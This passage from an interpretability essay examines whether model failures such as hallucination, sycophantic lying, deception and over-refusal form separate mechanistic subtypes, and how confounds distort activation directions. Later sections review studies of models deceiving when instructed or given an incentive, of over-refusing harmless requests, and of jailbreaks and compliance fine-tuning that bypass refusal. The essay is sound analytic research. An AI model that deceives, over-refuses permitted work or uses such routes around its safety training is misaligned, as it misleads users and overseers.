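Suppose two models refuse whenever x₁ + x₂ is high at layer 16, and word the refusal according to which coordinate is larger. In model A, a single detector recognises unsuitable requests, and a topic unit sends its signal to x₁ for violent requests and to x₂ for unclear ones. In model B, one detector writes to x₁ and another, which shares no parts with the first, writes to x₂. If both models have the same activations at layer 16 and the same later layers, every steering experiment at or after layer 16 will give the same results in both. Steering along x₁ and x₂ will cause refusals at equal rates but in different styles, much as steering along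 the 11 refusal directions did.

The models still differ in why they over-refuse. Suppose each refuses some harmless questions that contain violent words and some that are merely short. In model A, both mistakes come from the same detector, so correcting it could fix both. In model B, each mistake comes from a different detector. They are two failure subtypes because a developer could correct either detector and leave the other mistake as common as before. A repair at layer 16 could stop both mistakes in either model, but it might also stop justified refusals.

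To tell the models apart, a researcher has to intervene on the detectors themselves, before layer 16.

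## Can the choice of examples create subtypes?

The choice of examples can create subtypes. A difference-in-means direction includes every average difference between its positive and negative examples, so two contrast sets for the same failure can give very different directions if the positive and negative examples in one set also differ in topic, answer format or length. These unwanted differences are called confounds.

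### How a confound changes the cosine

Suppose a failure shifts the mean activation by m, whatever the topic, and a legal question shifts it by t. If 90% of the failures in a contrast set come from legal questions but only 50% of the correct answers do, the estimated direction is m + 0.4t. In general, the confound is

c = (p − q)t

where p and q are the shares of positive and negative examples with the property. The confound disappears when p = q, even if every example is about law.

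Now take two contrast sets that give m + c₁ and m + c₂. Suppose m, c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular to each other and the two confounds have the same length, ‖c‖. The dot product of the two directions is ‖m‖², and each has squared length ‖m‖² + ‖c‖², so

cosine = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖c‖²)

One failure mechanism can look like two when it is estimated from two sets of examples with different confounds. If the confounds are orthogonal to each other and to the failure signal, the cosine between the two estimated directions is 0.5 when each confound is as large as the signal and 0.2 when each is twice as large.

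This resembles the earlier formula for noise, but adding examples doesn't shrink a confound as it does noise. Split-half comparisons would not reveal the confound, because both halves of the first set contain c₁, so their directions may have a cosine near 1. Shuffling the subtype labels would not help either, because a random division mixes the topics evenly.

Confounds can also reverse a direction or make two mechanisms look alike:

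| First direction | Second direction | Cosine if ‖c‖ = ‖m‖ | Cosine if ‖c‖ = 2‖m‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + c₁ | m + c₂ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| m + c | m − c | 0 | −0.6 |
| m₁ + c | m₂ + c | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the same confound has opposite signs in the two sets. In the third row, two perpendicular failure signals of equal length share a confound. A cosine of 0.5 could come from either the first row or the third, so it is compatible with either one mechanism or two.

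### Six domains of hallucination

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's MLP neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate. They found these neurons using general-knowledge questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) asked whether such neurons also predict hallucination in other domains.

They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains. For every question, they recorded each MLP neuron's activation multiplied by the length of its output weight vector. They labelled every wrong answer a hallucination. This broad definition includes misjudging the sentiment of a financial sentence. They then trained a logistic regression on each domain, with a penalty that gives most neurons a weight of zero, and tested each one on all six domains. The table shows the average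 AUROC over the five models.

| Domain | Task | Answer format | AUROC on own domain | Mean AUROC on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Factual questions | Free text | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | Identifying a court's holding | Multiple choice (5) | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Sentiment classification | Three labels | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | School science questions | Multiple choice (4) | 0.802 | 0.584 |
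| Morality | Moral judgement | Two labels | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Code | Detecting vulnerabilities | Two labels | 0.585 | 0.507 |

Overall, the AUROC was 0.783 within domains and 0.563 across them. Every model showed a gap of between 0.16 and 0.29. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different populations of neurons in different domains and is not a single mechanism. They add that the search for universal hallucination features may be misguided.

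A permutation test indicates that the gap is not due to chance, but it cannot show that the subject matter causes it. The algebra above gives a rough idea of what a confound could do. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.783 means that the average scores of wrong and right answers are 1.11 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.563 means they are 0.22 apart, about a fifth as far. If activations vary equally in every direction, we should expect this drop when two directions have a cosine of 0.2. One mechanism with confounds twice as large as the failure signal would produce that cosine, but six mostly separate mechanisms could also produce the same drop.

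The domains differ in task and answer format as well as subject, and the pattern of transfer suggests that format matters. Law and science, the only multiple-choice domains, transferred best, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. In Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.873 and 0.845, close to those within each domain. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that legal and scientific questions both require structured reasoning, but the shared format explains the result equally well. Morality and code both have two labels but did not transfer to each other. This is only weak evidence against format as the whole explanation, because the code classifier barely worked on code.

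Some single-model results also fit a confound better than they fit unrelated mechanisms. From law to morality, the average AUROC was 0.552, close to guessing, but it was 0.78 in Nemotron, 0.75 in Qwen, 0.37 in Mistral and 0.26 in Phi. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.26 separates the two groups as well as one with 0.74, but ranks them in the wrong order. If legal and moral errors had nothing in common, we would expect about 0.5 in every model.

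Vaddi and Vaddi interpret AUROCs below 0.5 as a sign that some neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. This description is accurate, but the cause may be a confound that correlates with errors in opposite directions in the two domains, as in the second row of the earlier table. For example, a model's errors might occur with high confidence in one domain and low confidence in another. Errors might also fall mostly on one answer label, but Vaddi and Vaddi do not report whether they do.

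The choice of neurons was not very stable either. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five random seeds and measured the Jaccard similarity of the selected neurons, which is the number two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The mean was 0.467, so two sets of equal size would share about 64% of their neurons. The rest changed even though the domain stayed the same, possibly because the penalty picks somewhat arbitrarily among neurons that carry similar information. Vaddi and Vaddi take the similarity as evidence of a genuine signal, and it may be. To show that two domains use different neurons, however, we would need to know that their overlap is clearly below 0.467, and the paper doesn't report overlap between domains.

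Changing only the prompt also changed which neurons were selected. When Vaddi and Vaddi told the models to think step by step, the number of neurons selected for general questions fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi. If different neurons were enough to show different mechanisms, we would have to conclude that each style of prompt has its own mechanism.

The neurons may not cause hallucinations. When Vaddi and Vaddi set them to zero in three models and tested 200 new questions per domain, the hallucination rate in the neurons' own domain changed by only 0.2 percentage points. They describe the neurons as diagnostic markers, and a difference between markers cannot show that the hallucinations have different causes, as subtypes require. Their advice to recalibrate a detector for each domain is better supported, because it holds whatever the reason for the failed transfer.

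### A shared direction that most probes miss

If a confound in a probe's training examples is larger than the failure signal, the probe will rely mostly on the confound. It may then fail on other examples, even though the model has a direction that works for both sets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case.

One study trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again after adding the biography of an expert user who proposed an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. In the control, the user had the same biography but proposed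 the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both cases. The probes trained on statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single probe. So one direction separated truth from falsehood in all of them, and the narrower probes had missed it. By the hallucination study's reasoning, that failure would have meant that sycophantic lying needed its own mechanism.

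Such a direction may still not represent anything the datasets share. Suppose truth has the direction (1, 0) in one domain and (0, 1) in another. A probe along their normalized sum, (0.71, 0.71), keeps 71% of the separation in each domain, although the two share no truth direction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

Testing a probe on a domain left out of its training would help, because there is no particular reason to expect a sum of directions learned from the training domains to work on a new domain. The probes trained only on statements mostly failed this test on sycophantic lies. However, the format also changed, from complete sentences written in advance to answers the model chose from lettered options. Testing the probes on right and wrong answers to the same multiple-choice questions, with no opinion from the user, would show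 how much of the failure comes from the format.

Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific directions coexist. When they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on single domains, each probe worked on its own domain but performed near chance on the others. Two domains may therefore have both kinds of direction, whether probes transfer well or poorly between them.

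The probes also show that an ordinary cosine can be misleading. The probe for definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, but the cosines between most pairs of probes were near zero. The activations varied mainly along fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights on the other dimensions affect its angle but barely change its scores, like the parts of a steering vector that don't affect later layers.

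Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance of the test data. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This improvement is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and probes that score the same examples alike will also classify them alike.

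### Post-training may separate sycophantic lies

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seems to have made sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, probes trained on statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively.

This is better evidence of a real difference than failed transfer in a single model. The types of example stayed the same while the model changed, so the choice of topic and format cannot easily explain the drop. In two Qwen models, however, the effect appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so it depends partly on how the probe is trained. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

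Their steering experiment gives slight support to specific directions. Steering the smaller Llama model along most of the specific directions increased the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by about 7%. However, the questions were all factual, which favoured directions derived from factual statements, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one.

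### Labels, topics, formats and lengths

Other researchers have measured how much particular confounds can distort a direction. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama 3.2 1B whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailment questions right and all the contradiction questions wrong. A vector computed from its successes and failures on this dataset therefore also separates the two labels.

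When Yuan and Vlachos added their vector only to the contradiction questions, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. But adding it to questions the model already answered correctly lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% and turned 298 of 500 answers into false contradictions. In their comparisons, directly raising the score of the "contradiction" label had the same effect. The vector seems to have changed the label without repairing the reasoning. The exact figures need some caution because the paper's text describes steering strengths of 0.5 and below as too weak to fix the errors, while one of its tables shows perfect accuracy at 0.25.

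A label confound could easily create a false subtype. Suppose a model wrongly accepts claims about medicine and wrongly rejects claims about history, and the same mechanism causes both errors. The directions for the two errors would be m + c and m − c, where m represents the shared mechanism and c represents accepting rather than rejecting a claim. If c is much larger than m, the two directions would be nearly opposite even though the mechanism is the same.

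Topic can have a similarly large effect. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) grouped examples of ten concepts from a steering benchmark into five topics. They compared a dataset with the natural mix of topics to one of the same size that drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed dataset, a steering vector based on mean activations had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its benchmark score fell by 46%. Removing the topic direction fully restored the score.

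If the vector is m + c, its cosine of 0.849 with c means that c makes up 72% of its squared length and m 28%. A second dataset for the same concept, equally skewed towards an unrelated topic, would therefore give a vector with a cosine of only 0.28 to the first. Xenos and colleagues created the imbalance deliberately, but a researcher who collects failures from different benchmarks could easily produce one by accident.

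Format can matter more than the property a researcher wants to study. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, examined function vectors, which add up the outputs of a few attention heads that help a model infer a task from examples in its prompt. For the same task, such as giving a word's opposite, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Within one type of format, vectors from different tasks had a mean cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

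The prompt format used to make each vector also affected the model's output. The researchers added vectors for "opposite" while the model processed "salty". The vector from open-ended English prompts made "sweet" more likely, the one from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts favoured an opening bracket. Patching activations from one format into another identified the same attention heads. The same components therefore seem to have produced the nearly perpendicular vectors, which is one of the clearest reasons not to count mechanisms by the angles between vectors.

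Prompt length is easier to control. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) measured how widely a small model's activations spread over different directions when it answered honestly and when it lied as part of a role-play. The average was 0.160 for honest answers and 0.238 for lies, but the prompts for lies were longer. Padding the honest prompts to the same length with repeated filler raised their average to 0.179, so length accounted for about a quarter of the original difference.

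The same experiments illustrate how a shared confound can hide subtypes. A probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored perfectly on the other two. But every lie followed the same role-play instructions, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. Nyoma warns that the probe may have detected the instructions instead of deception. With only 12 facts per subject, the perfect scores are weak evidence that lies about different subjects share a mechanism.

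### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most datasets of deceptive answers come from models instructed to deceive, which leaves open whether spontaneous deception works the same way. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit information. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt only gave the model a reason to deceive. For instance, the model had to compile a factory's safety log, and reporting an injury would lead to a heavy fine.

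When Luikham computed directions from the tokens of the replies, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission at one layer. Both cosines rose after Luikham removed the direction that separates the two settings, so some of the difference came from the settings. Luikham interprets the cosine as evidence of a shared component, which seems likely. But the algebra shows that we cannot determine from a cosine near 0.5 whether the rest of each direction belongs to another mechanism or to a confound.

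The probes are more informative because they transferred better one way than the other. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed examples with 98% accuracy, averaged over honest and deceptive replies. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on spontaneous examples. The gap was much larger when the probe had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on spontaneous examples recognised every instructed fabrication, but one trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

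If the two mechanisms were entirely separate, we would have no reason to expect transfer in either direction. A confound in the instructed examples explains the asymmetry more naturally. Suppose spontaneous deception gives the direction m and instructed deception gives m + c, where c reflects the instruction to deceive and is orthogonal to m. A probe along m separates honest from deceptive replies by ‖m‖ in both settings. A probe along m + c relies partly on the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous examples. If c is twice as long as m, this probe separates the spontaneous examples by only 45% of ‖m‖. Luikham suggests other explanations, including subtler traces of spontaneous deception and noisier labels, and all of these could contribute.

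At the last token of the prompt, before the model replied, the cosines were close to zero: 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Even so, steering with the instructed direction from this position raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, and subtracting the spontaneous direction reduced the score for instructed fabrication from over 90 to 38. The comparison is not exact, because the cosines are for layer 35 and the steering used layers 19 to 32. The study also covers only one model and relies on another language model's ratings, but its steering results make two unrelated mechanisms less plausible than the cosines alone would suggest.

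### Separating the failure from its confounds

The most direct remedy is to vary the factors independently, so that every topic appears in every format with both failures and successes. Suppose a failure adds m to the activation, a legal question adds t, and a failure on a legal question adds a further vector i. Comparing failures with successes separately within each topic, as in the toy network, gives

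other topics: m

legal questions: (m + t + i) − t = m + i

The quantity i is what remains of the proposed subtype. If i is close to zero, the apparent difference came from the mix of examples. If i is large, the model represents the failure differently on legal questions, and it makes sense to look for different components. Opiełka and colleagues crossed seven tasks with three formats in this way, and researchers have also used crossed designs to study sycophancy.

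For the hallucination study, this would mean asking each domain's questions both as free text and as multiple choice, with the correct letter varied at random. If hallucination is specific to domains, a classifier trained on legal free-text answers should work on legal multiple-choice answers and fail on scientific free-text ones. If the original gap came from format, we should see the reverse. The researcher would also need to balance the answers so that errors do not fall mostly on one label.

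When rebalancing is impossible, a researcher can project out a known confound, as Xenos and colleagues did with topic. This is riskier because the topic direction might overlap with part of the failure mechanism, in which case the projection would remove a real difference along with the artifact.

Another option is to compare different completions of the same prompt, which keeps the prompt's topic, format and length fixed. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Akarlar reports that 27 prompts produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions, though the breakdown by category adds up to 28. The model starts each completion of a prompt in the same state, so any later difference begins with the random choice of a token.

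Same-prompt comparisons have their own selection problem. They worked for 13 of 14 prompts with a false premise but only 4 of 14 ordinary factual prompts. They also leave out every question the model always gets wrong, so they would miss a stable error caused by a stored misconception. A direction computed from tokens after the completions diverge may also reflect the wording of the answer.

Testing across formats can reveal confounds the researcher did not think to balance. A proposed repair should also leave unchanged the cases the model already handles well, and Yuan and Vlachos exposed the label confound by checking this. But passing a test across formats doesn't show that a representation drives the behaviour. Opiełka and colleagues found other attention heads whose outputs stayed more similar across formats, and vectors from these heads promoted "sweet" whichever format they came from.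 In the original format, however, these vectors usually changed the model's answers less than function vectors did.

A format can also be part of a real subtype. For example, a model may get some multiple-choice questions wrong because it tends to pick the first option, a mechanism that has no counterpart in free-text answers. Averaging over formats would hide this mechanism, but comparing failures with successes within each format would preserve it.

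## Are early and late errors in one process two kinds of failure?

If some of a model's errors begin early in its computation and others begin late, the model may have two mechanisms, or it may have a single chain of steps that can fail at more than one point. Even if there is only one chain, the two groups of errors may deserve separate names if they need different repairs. Much of the evidence comes from research on how models recall facts.

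### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" when they give the right answer, "Apple". They describe three steps:

1. Early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject, Beats Music, to the residual stream at the subject's last token. This step is known as enrichment.
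2. Attention passes the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the answer from the enriched subject.

To see what the subject's position contained, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into token scores as if it were the model's final output. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens were related to the subject. Disabling early MLP blocks in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while disabling attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

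The last step varies more than the list suggests. In GPT-2, the answer was the top token in some attention block's output for 68% of the prompts. It was the top token in some MLP block's output for 31%, including prompts where no attention block had extracted it.

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied mainly Pythia 2.8B and found several independent contributions to the answer. Some attention heads attend to the subject and promote "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Others attend to the relation and promote many countries, whoever the subject is. The right answer scores highest because the contributions add up. Recall therefore seems to be a sequence of steps, the last of which has several parts that work in parallel.

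### Enrichment and extraction hallucinations

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used these steps to divide hallucinations into two types. They gave three models prompts about facts with a single correct answer. For each wrong reply, they applied the logit lens to every MLP block's output at the subject's last token and recorded the correct answer's best rank across layers.

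If the correct answer reached the top 1% of the vocabulary, they assumed that enrichment had worked and called the error an extraction hallucination. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment hallucination. For example, they counted it as an extraction hallucination when Llama 2 placed the musician Darrell Nulisch in Chicago instead of Dallas, and as an enrichment hallucination when it gave Japan as the origin of mantecadas, a Spanish pastry.

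| Model | Correct answers | Enrichment errors (share of all errors) | Extraction errors (share of all errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The threshold divides a continuous quantity. For Llama 2 it lies at rank 320, so an error with the correct answer at rank 319 is classed differently from one at rank 321. Yu and colleagues chose 1% because the answer passed this mark for the vast majority of correct replies. But the shares in the table would change with a different threshold, and Yu and colleagues report the shares only for this one.

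A low rank does not always prevent recall, either. In experiments by Geva and colleagues, when attention extracted the right answer, that answer's average rank at the subject's position was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens, or 2%. This measure differs from that of Yu and colleagues, who took the best rank over all layers and looked only at MLP outputs. A few answers ranked very far down could also have skewed the average. Still, a model can apparently extract some answers that are ranked far from the top.

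To check that the division was real, Yu and colleagues compared the two groups on other measures. Adding random noise to the subject's initial vector did not overturn the wrong answer in 86% of trials for enrichment errors, compared with 45% for extraction errors. But splitting any continuous quantity in two produces groups that differ in whatever correlates with it. For example, people above and below 170 cm differ in average shoe size without being two kinds of people. Yu and colleagues also write that the models were less certain when they made enrichment errors, but their figures show slightly lower entropy for these errors, which means more certainty.

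Their causal evidence comes from activation patching. They added noise to the subject until the model favoured its wrong answer less, then swapped single activations between the noisy and original runs. Lower MLP blocks had the largest effects on enrichment errors, and upper attention blocks had the largest effects on extraction errors. This result supports the division better than the comparison of averages does, because the threshold does not guarantee it.

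However, the noisy runs were a poor substitute for correct ones. On average, the noise reduced the log ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's from 11.7 to 2.3, so the wrong answer was still about ten times as likely. Yu and colleagues also describe the exchange in both directions, so it is unclear whether they tested what causes an error or what repairs one.

Their proposed repair doesn't separate the two types of error. They fine-tuned the models with two extra goals: to raise the right answer's score in MLP outputs, and to raise it relative to the wrong answer's score in attention outputs. On reworded questions that Llama 2 had originally got wrong, accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. They trained both stages together, in layers 20 to 25, and did not report results for each type of error. The gain suggests that the method is useful, but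 it doesn't show that the two types need different treatment.

### One chain, two groups of errors

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) later adopted the division and lists the two types as separate causes. Yet Yu and colleagues themselves describe enrichment as a prerequisite of extraction. They found that attention failed to pick out the right answer in both types, and they describe a chain in which poor enrichment inevitably impairs extraction.

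Suppose the first stage of a chain succeeds on 90% of questions, and the second succeeds on 80% of the questions the first gets right. Out of 100 questions, 10 fail early, 18 (20% of the remaining 90) fail late, and 72 get correct answers. Sorting the 28 errors by where they began would give two groups that differ in their activations and probably in their average difficulty, as it would for any chain with two imperfect stages.

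The size of each group also depends on the other stage. If the first stage became perfect, late errors would rise from 18 to 20 even though the second stage had not changed. Something similar may happen as models grow. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses behaviour alone to separate factual errors in which the model has not stored the fact from those in which it has stored the fact but cannot recall it. Storage failures fell from 85% of facts in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors, as they would even if recall had become no worse.

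They tested 13 models and found that the strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of facts. The same models could not recall 26% to 34% of facts without writing out intermediate reasoning first. This suggests that most of the remaining errors are late ones, but the two measures are not equally strict. A fact counts as stored if the model completes it in at least one of two tasks that show the original Wikipedia passage. It counts as known only if the model passes all four questions about it, two of which reverse the fact.

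If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of these tasks, independently of the others, it would appear to store 99% of facts and know only 66%. The gap would come entirely from the scoring. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which makes this effect smaller, but the scoring probably still accounts for some of the reported gap.

A better reason to take the division seriously is that it predicts which facts thinking can recover. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. A single scale of difficulty might predict this too, since facts that the model can't complete even in their original context are probably the hardest.

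The boundary between storage and recall also differs from the one between enrichment and extraction. A model may store a fact in its weights but fail to add it to the subject's representation when someone asks about the fact from an unfamiliar angle. Calderon and colleagues would count this as a recall failure, while Yu and colleagues would count it as an enrichment error.

### Restoring the late state

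Activation patching can help distinguish a chain from parallel routes. The researcher copies the late stage's output from a correct run into a failed one. In a chain, this repairs both early and late errors, because an early fault can affect the answer only through the late stage. If the model uses one route for dates and another for names, restoring the name route's output repairs errors about names but not errors about dates.

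The table applies this to the 28 errors in the example, assuming that the second stage is equally reliable on every question.

| State restored | Result in a chain | Result with parallel routes |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first stage or route | Repairs 8 of 10 early errors and no late errors | Repairs only the first route's errors |
| Output of the second stage or route | Repairs all 28 errors | Repairs only the second route's errors |

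The researcher has to restore only the components that make up the proposed late stage. Every route in a transformer eventually writes to the residual stream at the last token, so copying that whole vector after the final layer would repair every error in any model. When contributions from different routes add up, as Chughtai and colleagues found, restoring one route might also outweigh a mistake in another without correcting it. Checking whether the faulty route still promotes its wrong answer after the patch can reveal this.

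In patching experiments, Yu and colleagues found that upper attention blocks mattered most only for extraction errors. This pattern may look more like parallel routes than a single process, but they restored only one layer at a time. That may be too little to repair an enrichment error, because Geva and colleagues found that attention extracted the answer in about two layers per prompt on average.

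Restoring a late state also differs from repairing the late process. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall in several languages and found that Llama 3.2 3B tends to retrieve the answer in English and then translate it in its last layers. In 78.3% of the model's errors, the right English answer never became the top prediction. In the other 21.7%, it did, but the model failed to produce the word in the target language.

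Lu and colleagues built a steering vector for each stage. With the translation vector, the model converted 68% of correct English answers, up from about 40%. This vector cannot repair an early error, because a faithful translation of a wrong English answer is still wrong. Copying in the state that follows a correct translation should repair both early and late errors. So even when a repair fixes only some of the errors, they could all come from a single chain of stages.

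In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe two routes by which evidence of an error reaches a probe. They trained probes to detect hallucinations in 12 models, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. This changed the probe's output for some answers, while for others the probe relied on the answer alone. The first group contained more correct answers and better-known subjects. With either route, the error itself could have arisen at any stage of recall.

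### Sternberg's two criteria

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to divide mental processes into stages they could not observe. In 1969, Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factors method, which relies on the fact that when stages run one after another, their times add up to the total. Suppose blurring a digit slows people's responses by 50 milliseconds, and making them compare it with a longer list slows them by 80. If both changes together add 130 milliseconds, they probably affect different stages. If they add 200, their effects interact, and they probably affect a common stage.

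Accuracy follows a different rule because the success rates of successive stages multiply. In the example, halving the success rate of either stage reduces accuracy from 72% to 36%, and halving both reduces it to 18%. Now suppose half the questions use a route that succeeds 90% of the time and the rest use one that succeeds 80% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 85%. Halving the first route's success rate lowers overall accuracy by 22.5 percentage points, halving the second's lowers it by 20, and halving both lowers it by 42.5.

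Researchers could apply this to a language model by weakening two components separately and then together. Effects that multiply would suggest that the components form a chain, and effects that add would suggest separate routes. The calculation assumes that questions that are hard for one stage don't tend to be hard for the other, which may be false for questions about obscure facts.

The results from Calderon and colleagues include an interaction of the kind Sternberg looked for. When GPT-5 had to produce the answer itself, reversing a question reduced its recall of stored facts from 82.9% to 74%. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in any of the 13 models. If reversal makes retrieval harder and the options make retrieval less necessary, both act on the same stage. Part of the interaction may arise because multiple-choice questions are easier,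 which leaves less room for a difference between direct and reversed questions.

Sternberg later proposed a more general criterion, separate modifiability, under which two processes are distinct if we can change each one without changing the other. Successive stages can meet this criterion. For example, we could improve a model's translator without changing how the model recalls the English answer, or the reverse. Separate modifiability shows that the stages are real parts of the process, but not whether they run in sequence or in parallel. Testing for it also requires a separate measure of each part, since the final answer depends on both.

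### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A chat model may also refuse in two stages, first recognising that a request is harmful and then deciding to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations in three chat models at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after it.

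At the first position, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. At the second position, they grouped by whether the model refused. The fixed tokens seem to matter for the decision to refuse, because leaving them out reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. At the best layer for each, steering along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse 100%, so refusal rates alone could not separate the two roles. The researchers then added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed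 the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

This is good evidence that the directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a typical refusal word, so a push towards "No" could hide a change in that judgement. Fine-tuning provides a cleaner comparison. After training on examples of compliance, the models accepted harmful requests, but their activations at the first position still marked these requests as harmful. The training seems to have changed the decision without changing the recognition of harm, which is one of the two results that separate modifiability requires.

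A model that wrongly accepts a harmful request could have failed at either stage. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes made a harmful request look harmless at the first position, which would be an early error. Other jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) weakened the refusal signal while the request still looked harmful, which would be a late error. Both kinds of error could occur in a single chain.

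Over-refusal fits a simple chain less well. In Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused generally looked harmless at the first position. The decision stage may have made the error, or alarming words such as "kill" may reach it by a second route that bypasses the judgement of harm. Zhao and colleagues favour an explanation based on surface features. To test for a second route, a researcher could stop the later tokens from attending to the alarming word while restoring the original activation at the end of the request. If the refusals stopped, the word must have been affecting the decision by a second route.

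The labels "harmful" and "harmless" also depend on a cutoff. Zhao and colleagues assigned each activation to the group whose average it resembled more, and they acknowledge that the best boundary may lie elsewhere. As with the 1% threshold, moving the boundary could change nearby requests from early to late errors without any change in the model.

### Two diseases of one cascade

Two faults in the same process can be different kinds of failure. Blood clots through a cascade of reactions in which one clotting factor activates another. People with haemophilia A lack working factor VIII, and people with haemophilia B lack working factor IX. Both faults disrupt the same cascade and cause very similar symptoms, but doctors count them as two diseases because patients need different replacement factors.

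Doctors can also give activated factor VII, which bypasses both faults and can help patients with either disease, but they still diagnose the two diseases separately. Similarly, if restoring the late state of a chain repaired both early and late hallucinations, that would show that they share a later step, but the two could still be useful subtypes for a developer who wants to repair the original fault.

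The medical comparison sets a demanding standard, however. A patient has a stable defect that a blood test can identify, and the result predicts which treatment will work. The label given to a hallucination would have to predict which repair will work. The separate vectors that Lu and colleagues built for recall and translation come fairly close to meeting this standard. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that a model needs different interventions when it represents the right answer but outputs a competing one than when it lacks the knowledge.

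Enrichment and extraction hallucinations have not yet met this standard. A direct test would label errors using several thresholds, then train one copy of the model only to enrich subjects and another only to extract answers. If the first copy mainly corrected enrichment errors and the second mainly corrected extraction errors, including on new questions, developers would have good reason to treat them as two subtypes. If the results depended heavily on the threshold, it would be more accurate to describe each error by how much of the answer reached the late stage.

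## What does a double dissociation under ablation prove?

A double dissociation can prove that two behaviours don't simply rise and fall together with one underlying quantity, but not that each behaviour has its own mechanism. In a language model, the pattern may also come from how a researcher chose or removed the components.

### One lesion or two

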